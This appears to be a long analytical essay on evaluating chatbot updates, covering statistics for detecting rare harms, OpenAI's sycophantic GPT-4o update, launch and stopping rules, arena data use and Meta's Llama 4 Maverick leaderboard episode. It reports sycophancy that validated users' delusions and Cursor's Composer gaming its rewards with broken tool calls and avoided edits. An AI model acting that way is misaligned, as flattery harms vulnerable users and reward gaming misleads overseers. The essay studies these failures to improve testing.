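OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most useful public figures on users in distress. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly. Some clinicians think OpenAI understates the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both sets of figures could be right, since most people prone to delusional thinking are not in crisis in any particular week.

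These figures count people in distress, whether or not a model harmed them. Many would be unwell whichever model they used. An A/B test can distinguish harm caused by a model from distress that would have occurred anyway, because both groups start with about the same share of vulnerable people.

To detect a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, the provider needs roughly this many users in each group:

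7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the usual allowance for a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Starting from 0.07%, the formula gives:

| Weekly rate rises to | Users needed in each group | Extra people a week among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (double) | 34,000 | 350,000 |
| 0.105% (up by half) | 112,000 | 175,000 |
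| 0.0875% (up by a quarter) | 400,000 | 88,000 |
| 0.077% (up by a tenth) | 2.4 million | 35,000 |

A very large company could detect the change in the last row, though a small one never could. The very large company would also have the most people to protect.

Imperfect detection increases the number of users a test needs. If the provider's software catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, it would flag 56 real cases and 100 false ones among 100,000 users of the old model. Detecting a doubling in real cases would take about 92,000 users in each group instead of 34,000.

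Simulated conversations can reveal rare failures without a large public test. If a model mishandles one in ten of the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis, it fails 0.007% of all users, and a provider would need about 43,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. In 300 simulated conversations with such users, the provider would see about 30. It can't use that result to estimate how often the failure happens in real life, because simulated cases may be chosen to be difficult. OpenAI, for example, deliberately picks ones that are likely to go wrong.

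### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a test missing a harm involved a common fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished giving all ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this had happened.

OpenAI put a candidate update through several checks. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on prepared questions to measure its maths, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested potentially frontier models for dangerous capabilities and had red teams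 attack them. If the candidate still looked good, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users and examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

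The offline results were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
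|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it, then watched early usage and feedback for two days |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed explanation |

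### The version called HH

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that engineers had made many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

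Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. If the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem before launch, which is a much clearer warning than a feeling that something was off.

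The accounts also differ on the rollback. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a March version called GG, which was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. So after the rollback, many users still had a sycophantic model, though a milder one.

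### Why a larger test would not have helped

OpenAI made two separate mistakes. It had no measure of sycophancy in its launch process, and it let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts.

Testing with more users would not have corrected either of these. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test on 1% of them would have included 5 million people, enough for every row of the table of sample sizes. But with the measures OpenAI was using, a larger test would only have made the company more certain that people liked HH.

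Measuring the flattery itself would have taken few answers. If graders found flattery in 5% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new one's, about 430 answers from each model would be enough to detect the difference with the usual 80% probability. A few people could grade those in a day or two.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the vibe checks. The Times reported that some experts were more surprised that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Such a test would have given OpenAI a number to support the testers' unease. But a provider can only write tests for faults that somebody has already thought of, and an experienced tester may sense a new kind of fault before anyone has a test for it. Willison's criticism therefore applies to more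 launches than the experts' does.

Other developers have also missed warnings, as Microsoft did when it tested Bing in India. In August and September 2025, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic later said its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. Sycophancy is a concern across the industry, and experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

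### What OpenAI has changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI had a measure of sycophancy by that August, when its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The April test lacked this kind of measurement. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar software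 graded the tests, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to give answers that such software scores well.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Clinicians who judged responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a provider shouldn't rely on a single expert's judgement of such responses.

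Outside evaluations are mixed. In October 2025, a team from Stanford University and the child safety group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A year later, after extensive testing, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had described its models' results on its own teen safety tests as strong.

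OpenAI now publishes less about sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the system card for an August update, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) list no section on it among their safety tests, though both include long simulated conversations about mental health. The company may still test for sycophancy privately, but outsiders can't tell. They would also find it hard to check the promise to block bad launches, because a blocked launch normally leaves no public record. Georgetown Law (2025) has proposed that companies reduce the risks of sycophancy through independent evaluation, audits and public disclosure.

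### When the tests disagree

With the new tests, OpenAI soon faced another conflict, this time between bad offline results and reassuring ones from users. Before an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out unsafe replies. On self-harm, 9.9% of the model's replies violated OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it was replacing, a statistically significant increase. In an online experiment with real users, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It launched the update and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

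OpenAI may have made the right decision. It designs these conversations to be difficult, and the new model still did better than the version from May, which scored 85.2%. ChatGPT also has safeguards around the model that may stop some bad replies. OpenAI published the unfavourable result, so outsiders can judge the decision.

But seeing no increase is weak evidence unless the experiment was large enough to detect one. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the old model mishandles 1% of those messages and the new one 3%, detecting the difference takes about 765 such messages in each group, or about 1.5 million messages of all kinds per group. ChatGPT has far more traffic than that, but OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error with its finding, so readers can't tell whether the experiment contradicted the offline test or was too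 small to confirm it.

A smaller example shows how "no significant increase" can mislead. If a provider finds 14 cases of harm among 20,000 users of the old model and 18 among 20,000 users of the new one, the difference is not significant. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 fewer cases to 15 more, so the new model might be safer than the old one or cause about twice as many cases of harm.

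### A rule for launching

A provider should decide before the test which evidence can overrule which. The following rule would cover most conflicts:

1. Votes, ratings and return visits can decide between models that have passed every safety and behaviour test. They can't excuse a failed test.
2. If an offline test shows more harm and real use shows no change, the provider waits until the live data can rule out an increase larger than a limit it set in advance. Otherwise it fixes the model or keeps the old one for the affected conversations.
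3. If experienced testers have a doubt that no existing test covers, the provider delays the launch while it builds one. The testers supply examples, and several other people grade a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.
4. If nobody can find a way to measure the doubt, a senior person who does not answer for the product's growth decides, and records the reasons.

The third step would probably have delayed HH's launch by about a week. In August 2026, the second step would have required either a more precise online result or a partial launch. OpenAI already had a way to do a partial launch, since it had been sending some sensitive conversations to safer models since 2025.

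One objection is that testers may simply dislike change. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) scored 2,100 responses from three OpenAI models in emotionally difficult conversations and found no statistically detectable difference in empathy. The study compared GPT-4o with two smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and didn't test GPT-4o's direct successor. Still, many people can sincerely report a fault that careful measurement doesn't find, so a tester's doubt should lead to a measurement rather than automatically block a launch.

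Someone must also be willing to apply the rule when doing so would lose users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told OpenAI's staff in October 2025 that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because the product is useful. People often do return for that reason, but HH also did well on return visits.

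### Stopping conditions

The provider should also write down what would stop the test early. Some events should pause it after a single credible case, such as a model giving suicide instructions to a suicidal user or an agent deleting somebody's files and hiding it. The person in charge then reads the conversation and decides whether the test can resume.

For more common faults, the provider needs a threshold for pausing the test. Suppose the old model encourages a user's delusion about twice a day in a group the size of the test group. The provider could pause the test on any day with seven or more cases. If the new model is no worse, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5% on any one day and 6% over two weeks. If the new model triples the rate, the chance of an alarm is about 39% on the first day and 78% within three days. If it only doubles the rate, the chance of an alarm within a week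 is about 56%, so the provider should also compare the totals for the two groups at the end.

A provider can reasonably stop a test for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the model a success, because a false alarm delays the test by a day or two and everyone can still use the old model. But a provider that checks the ratings every morning and launches on the first good day will sometimes mistake luck for improvement, so the launch decision should wait until the planned end of the test.

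These conditions work only if the provider is counting the right harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### How long to follow users

A test lasting a few days can reveal rudeness and obvious flattery, but dependence and delusions can take weeks to develop. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. For some people, the effects lasted weeks or months. These reports don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, but they suggest that a provider should follow users for at least a month after changing a model's tone or memory. The study that linked heavy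 chatbot use to loneliness followed its 981 participants for four weeks. An arena can't track people this way because its visitors may see only one answer from each model.

Average use can hide a serious problem. If a new model leads 1% of users to spend three more hours a day with it, average daily use rises by less than two minutes, which would look like a modest success. The provider should look separately at the heaviest users and check whether their conversations have become more emotional or mention fewer other people. It should also include everyone assigned to each version in the analysis, even those who stopped using the product, since some may have left because it upset them.

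Dependence may become visible only when a product changes or disappears. When Replika, an app for creating AI friends, began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Outside testers of ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. A provider that ends a long test should ask participants how they feel about losing the model and offer help to those who take it badly.

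Longer tests also expose people to a possible fault for longer. A provider can limit this by starting with simulated users, then running a short test, and finally a month-long one with the stopping conditions in place. After launch, it can keep a small random group on the old model for another two or three months, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the new model's users with.

### Finding faults after launch

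The strongest argument against such caution is that real use exposed HH's problems within days. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. The company concluded that real use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss. If it had held every update for a month, users would also have waited longer for better answers and safety fixes.

But the people in the A/B test were real users too, and their ratings had favoured HH. The main difference after launch may have been that people knew about the update. Altman had announced it on X, and users could compare answers in public. One user got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. A provider could get the same kind of scrutiny from a few thousand volunteers who know they are trying a new version, as OpenAI proposed in May 2025.

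The milder fault in GG also took much longer to show up in public use. In March, OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. GG became the default again after the April rollback, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, a less validating replacement, until August. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has endorsed may see nothing to complain about, whereas people quickly share a ridiculous answer about a cereal cafe online.

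OpenAI also chose the speed of the rollout, which reached everyone about a day after it started. If the October estimate of 0.07% held then, about 350,000 of its 500 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If OpenAI had stopped at 10% of users over that weekend and told them about the change, those users would probably have made the same complaints, and 90% of the vulnerable people would never have talked to HH.

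## Training on test traffic and publishing a score for the right model

A provider keeps the prompts and votes from a test even if it never launches the variant it tested, and it can use them to train the next one. The next variant may be better for everyone, or only better at pleasing the people who took part in the test. The provider may also publish a score that one version earned and then release a different version. Either practice can leave people who choose a model by its rank with a worse model than they expected.

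### How test traffic becomes training data

A provider that runs its own servers receives every prompt an arena sends to its model and can log them all, including those from visitors who never vote. Arena removes personal details from the conversations it later shares with providers, but its policy doesn't specify whether it also does so before sending prompts to the model.

The provider can train a new variant on the prompts, paired with answers that voters liked. It can also train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a voter would choose, and use those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Or it can keep the conversations out of training, count how many are about code or in Russian, and adjust its other training data to match. When the provider enters the new variant on the same site, much the same users will ask it much the same kinds of questions.

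Some products train on user traffic continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor serves checkpoints of its Composer model to users, turns their reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

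Composer also learned two ways to get rewards it hadn't earned. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model sent a broken command to one of its tools, so Composer began sending broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the rewards after noticing that the model was making fewer edits. The company runs its own evaluations on every version before release, but no outside evaluator could review a model that changes every five hours.

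### Who gets the data

Half of *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns data, though the paper is best known for its count of private variants. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They used each provider's share of the battles to estimate its share of the data.

OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, which together is slightly more than all the open models received. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and another 41 with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

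Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The dispute is mostly about a label, because Arena was objecting to the critics' figure for fully open-source models alone. The critics' total for open-source and open-weight models together, 38.6%, is close to Arena's.

The estimates probably overstate how much data developers of open models received. If another company hosts an open model, that company gets the prompts. At the time, the developer had to ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of the data on its own model.

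Part of the inequality comes from testing many variants, since each codename collects its own prompts. When the researchers at Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues measured the highest share of a day's battles that any one model from each provider reached in early 2025: 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. These figures are rough. OpenAI's comes from 100 sampled battles, so the true rate could easily have been between 25% and 44%, and choosing each provider's busiest day biases the figures upward. But sampling error can't explain the tenfold gap between Reka and the two largest shares.

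LMArena said it showed new models more often to collect votes quickly, and top-voted models more often because visitors wanted to try them. Those are sensible reasons for a website, but the practice gives the most data to companies that launch often and already rank highly.

Singh and colleagues prefer a rule that Arena's founders proposed in 2024. It selects pairs of models in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about which is better. For a pair with *n* votes, that reduction is proportional to 1/√*n* − 1/√(*n* + 1). If votes on two pairs are equally hard to predict, a pair with 100 votes would appear about 1,000 times as often as one with 10,000. Singh and colleagues had seen no evidence that the site used the rule. Arena's current policy gives public models a "typically uniform" chance of appearing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience.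 The April 2026 version gave new and leading models as examples, which Arena has since removed.

Arena also stops showing older models. By spring 2025 it had cut 205 of the 243 public models to almost no battles, though its public code listed only 47 as retired. The cuts affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of open-source ones. A proprietary model was therefore about 1.7 times as likely as an open one to still be collecting data.

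Removing models can also distort scores, because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was removed early would have gained little from it. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final ranking. The case was extreme, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on the real site.

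Arena promised in 2025 to mark retired models clearly, and now says in its policy that it keeps a public list of every model it retires from battles. It hasn't adopted the critics' proposal to retire the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source).

### The ArenaHard experiment

Unequal access to Arena data matters only if training on the data helps. To measure how much it helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. The first copy's training data had no examples from Arena battles, the second's had 30% and the third's had 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128 examples.

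They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team selected from its visitors' questions. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, to check whether any gains carried over to other tasks.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
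|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The critics describe the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a machine, without human votes, so the result doesn't show whether scores would rise on the live site.

Arena is right that nobody should quote the 112% as a gain on its leaderboard. If visitors voted exactly as GPT-4o did, the improvement would equal about 200 Arena points, which is hard to believe for a leading model. The copy trained without Arena data scored low to begin with, while large developers already train on many conversations. Visitors also ask easier questions than those in ArenaHard.

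But the result still holds despite this objection, because all three copies faced the same prompts, rival and judge, and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points between two of them. Training on the Arena data must have improved the model's performance on Arena-style prompts. ArenaHard's rankings also have a 98.6% correlation with those from real votes, so developers use it to predict their Arena results. That correlation was measured on ordinary models, though, and may be weaker for a model trained on data so similar to the test.

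Most of the gain came from the first 30%, or about 50,000 examples. Going from 30% to 70% added only 7 points, barely more than chance might produce. A developer with some Arena data may therefore do much better than one with none, but having several times as much as a rival may matter less. Fifty thousand examples is not an unusual amount. Cohere's researchers analysed 197,217 single-exchange conversations that the site had sent to the company's models in under six months, and those were only part of the total.

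The MMLU result is weaker evidence than the critics suggest for their conclusion that the gains are specific to Arena. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires earlier in training, so teaching it to write clearer and more useful answers would probably leave its score unchanged too. The experiment shows that Arena data improves performance on Arena-style prompts, but leaves open whether people elsewhere would also prefer the new answers.

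Memorised questions can explain only a little of the effect on the live site. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches. LMArena's claim that no model can prepare for its prompts goes too far, since by its own account only about 70% of them are fresh each month. But even if a model had seen 9% of the prompts before and won 60% of those battles instead of 50%, its overall win rate would rise by only 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Arena points. Learning which subjects come up and what kind of answer wins could easily raise its score by more.

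### Learning what people want, or learning the test

Overfitting means learning features of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. A provider's customers will probably benefit if it learns from Arena votes that people want the answer before the explanation, but they may gain nothing if it learns that voters enjoy emoji and ask how many r's are in "strawberry". Arena users also strongly favor certain topics. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, nobody mentioned Chaucer, but dozens of questions were about *Star Trek*.

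LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when its data helps developers fit models to millions of people's preferences. That is true to the extent that Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model. A provider can check this by training two otherwise identical variants, one with the test data and one without, and comparing them in several settings.

| Comparison | If the variant learned what people want | If it overfitted to the arena |
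|---|---|---|
| New arena prompts, without close copies of old ones | Gain | Gain |
| The same votes, adjusted for length and formatting | Most of the gain remains | Much of it may disappear |
| Blind votes from a different group of people | Similar gain | Little or no gain |
| Realistic tasks with checkable answers | Same or better | Same or worse |

The comparison between groups of people is the most informative, but it needs many votes. With 3,000 direct votes between the two variants from each group, the standard error is about 6 points for each gain and about 9 for the difference between the gains. A gain of 40 points among arena voters and 10 among customers would be good evidence of overfitting, but gains of 40 and 30 would not. Arena never pairs two unreleased variants, so the provider would need more votes there.

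The second group can come from the provider's own product or from another leaderboard. Scale AI's Showdown, for example, occasionally interrupts people's ordinary chats and asks them to compare their current model with a random rival. But a different group may have the same weaknesses. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that Showdown's users also had strong preferences about style, including length and formatting. The provider therefore also needs tasks with checkable answers, and should include tests for flattery, because OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that a model can please a provider's own customers and still be bad for them.

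### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta launched two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

Meta's documentation described that version as "optimized for conversationality", but the public couldn't download it because Meta released a different model. The newsletter Interconnects reported in *Llama 4* that many users had already noticed Maverick behaving very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

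Two days after the launch, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have been more open about having tuned the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to tighten its rules and add the downloadable version to the site. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes.

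*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that answers in the battles were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reviewer for the technology site Beebom was baffled that voters kept choosing answers that were wordy and often wrong. That is one person's impression, but anyone can check it against the published battles.

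By 12 April the released version had a rank of its own, and it was 32nd.

Length and formatting don't account for most of the fall. With style control on, the experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth. The rest of its advantage over the released version must have come from things that style control doesn't measure, such as tone, emoticons or how readily it agreed with people. It may also have been better at conversation.

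The second place on Arena was misleading, but the released model wasn't especially bad. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many capability tests. Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models on Arena that spring, so the released model's 32nd place there was about as good as 15th of 101.

Meta spokeswoman Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". She said Meta had now released its open version. The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules, and the launch post did contain the word "experimental". But customers who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one that was ranked. Willison, who regretted missing the small print, called the score "completely worthless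 to me" because he couldn't use the model that got it.

According to a separate rumour, Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the model's uneven quality on early problems with the software that various services used to run it.

Mark Zuckerberg was more candid a few weeks later, when the released Maverick was in 35th place. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version to rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for benchmarks like Arena had "led us astray", because it had not produced the most use or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's assistant.

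Meta, whose assistant had almost a billion monthly users, was making the comparison between two groups of people. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a leaderboard that ranked his model 35th, and he gave no figures. Still, he was admitting that Meta had spent effort on the wrong goal, and few others could have known whether the gains reached ordinary users.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company. LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", in a passage that Slashdot quoted in *'Results Were Fudged'*.

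Meta had admitted using a special version for one leaderboard, while LeCun spoke of several benchmarks. He didn't name the others in the published excerpts, and he was leaving a company he had fallen out with. His remarks don't support the rumour about training on test questions, because he described choosing a different model for each test, which is another kind of cheating.

### Arena's rules on identity

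Maverick's experimental version could not get onto the leaderboard under today's rules. Arena now lists a model only if the public can download its weights or use it through a generally available service or API.

The one exception is for a provider that wants a score slightly before its official launch. It must offer the model by name in Arena's ordinary chat and agree to release it within two weeks, confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the tested one, and keep it accessible for 30 days. If the provider misses the deadline, releases something different or withdraws access early, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the public version. Since April, Arena has also tightened its wording to require global access, so a launch in one country would not be enough.

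These are improvements, but the written confirmation covers only early releases. A provider that tests a codenamed model and then launches in the usual way gets a preliminary score based on the earlier votes, without having to confirm that it launched the same model. New votes will correct the score over time, because they come from the version that Arena accesses after the launch.

The policy also doesn't define "identical". The same weights can behave quite differently with another system prompt or a different limit on how long the model reasons before it answers, and the current policy sets no rule for either.

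The rules also don't prevent unannounced changes. After 30 days a provider may withdraw the model, and at any time it could replace the model with a cheaper version under the same name. Arena would remove a model that someone "determined" was mismatched, but the policy doesn't specify who checks or how. The penalty is also mild, since a provider that loses its listing a week after launch has already had most of the publicity.

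### How to detect a mismatch

Models with open weights are the easiest to check. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on the prompts from published battles and compare its answers with those that voters saw. If it is the same model, the answers should be similar in typical length and style, though the wording will differ because models generate text partly at random.

A change like Maverick's would be obvious from the length of the answers. Suppose the tested model's answers average 600 tokens, the released model's average 500, and individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 300. With 200 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is 30 tokens, so a gap of 100 is more than three times what chance would typically produce. The classifiers and one-word fingerprints that people use to identify codenamed models would detect subtler differences.

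Comparing scores is a less reliable way to detect a switch. If the tested and released versions each have 3,000 votes, their scores could easily differ by up to about 18 points even if the models are identical. The winner of a large private test also tends to drop a little when new votes arrive, because some of its lead was luck. So a 10-point drop is not evidence of a switch. A version with weaker safeguards might also keep the same score.

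For closed models, Arena could save each codenamed model's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts, including requests the model should refuse, before taking it down. After the launch, Arena could send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. If 200 of the prompts were dangerous requests, a fall in refusals from 95% to 85% would show up clearly.

Arena should send those prompts through an ordinary customer account. A provider knows which requests come from Arena's account and could serve them a better model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and made the company's diesel cars run cleaner during them. There is no evidence that any provider does this, but the policy has no safeguard against it.

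A provider could also give Arena a hash of the weights when the test begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. With open weights, anyone could then confirm that the released file was the one Arena tested. With closed weights, only an auditor with access to the provider's servers could check. In either case, the hash would not cover the system prompt, which could still differ from the one used in the test.

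### A reporting form

Arena's public table already gives the most important statistics: a score, its margin of error and the number of votes. People who quote the table often keep only the rank. IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth in the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, so the order of those four models means almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues have proposed RULER, a standard benchmark report that combines a score corrected for luck with a range of plausible ranks for the model. A score from a public test should also come with facts about the model, the people exposed to it and the data. The form below gives these facts for Claude Fable 5, which led Arena's text leaderboard on 7 September 2026. The figures come from that week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

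| Field | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Exact version | "claude-fable-5", with no date or checkpoint |
| Settings and system prompt | Not given |
| Variants tried before release | Not public |
| Votes before release | Not given separately |
| Votes after release | Not given separately, 27,189 in total |
| Score and interval | 1507 ± 5 |
| Arena data the provider received | Not public |
| Arena data it used in training | Not public |
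| Safety review before the first outside user | Not in the table |

Only the score and interval are complete. They show that first place was a tie, because Claude Opus 4.6 was 2 points behind and the margin of error was 4 points.

The settings matter more now that many models can spend more or less effort on an answer. By 19 October, the label had become "claude-fable-5-high" and the score was 1504, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026). The new label is more informative, but it doesn't show whether all the earlier votes were for the "high" setting. Arena now puts a setting in the names of most new models in its changelog, which is an improvement.

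Arena could easily split the votes by date, which would prevent a common misreading. In a table Willison published, Gemini 2.5 Flash was already in joint second place with 3,325 votes on 17 April 2025, the day Google released a preview of it. Most of those votes must have come before the release. Arena has the dates, since it used them to recalculate Fable 5's scores in July.

Arena could also fill in the number of variants and the amount of data it shared. Anthropic would have to supply the rest. It publishes safety reports on its models, but the public table doesn't show whether it tested Fable 5 under a codename before release. Readers therefore can't tell whether the safety review came before anyone outside the company used the model.

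Most of this form would reveal very little if providers filled it in at launch, and any who object that it gives away trade secrets could report training data in broad ranges, such as "10,000 to 100,000 Arena conversations". The data field would still be the hardest to fill in accurately, because a large company may mix prompts from many sources and lose track of where each came from. The first field takes one line, which for Maverick would have been "experimental chat version, not available to download".
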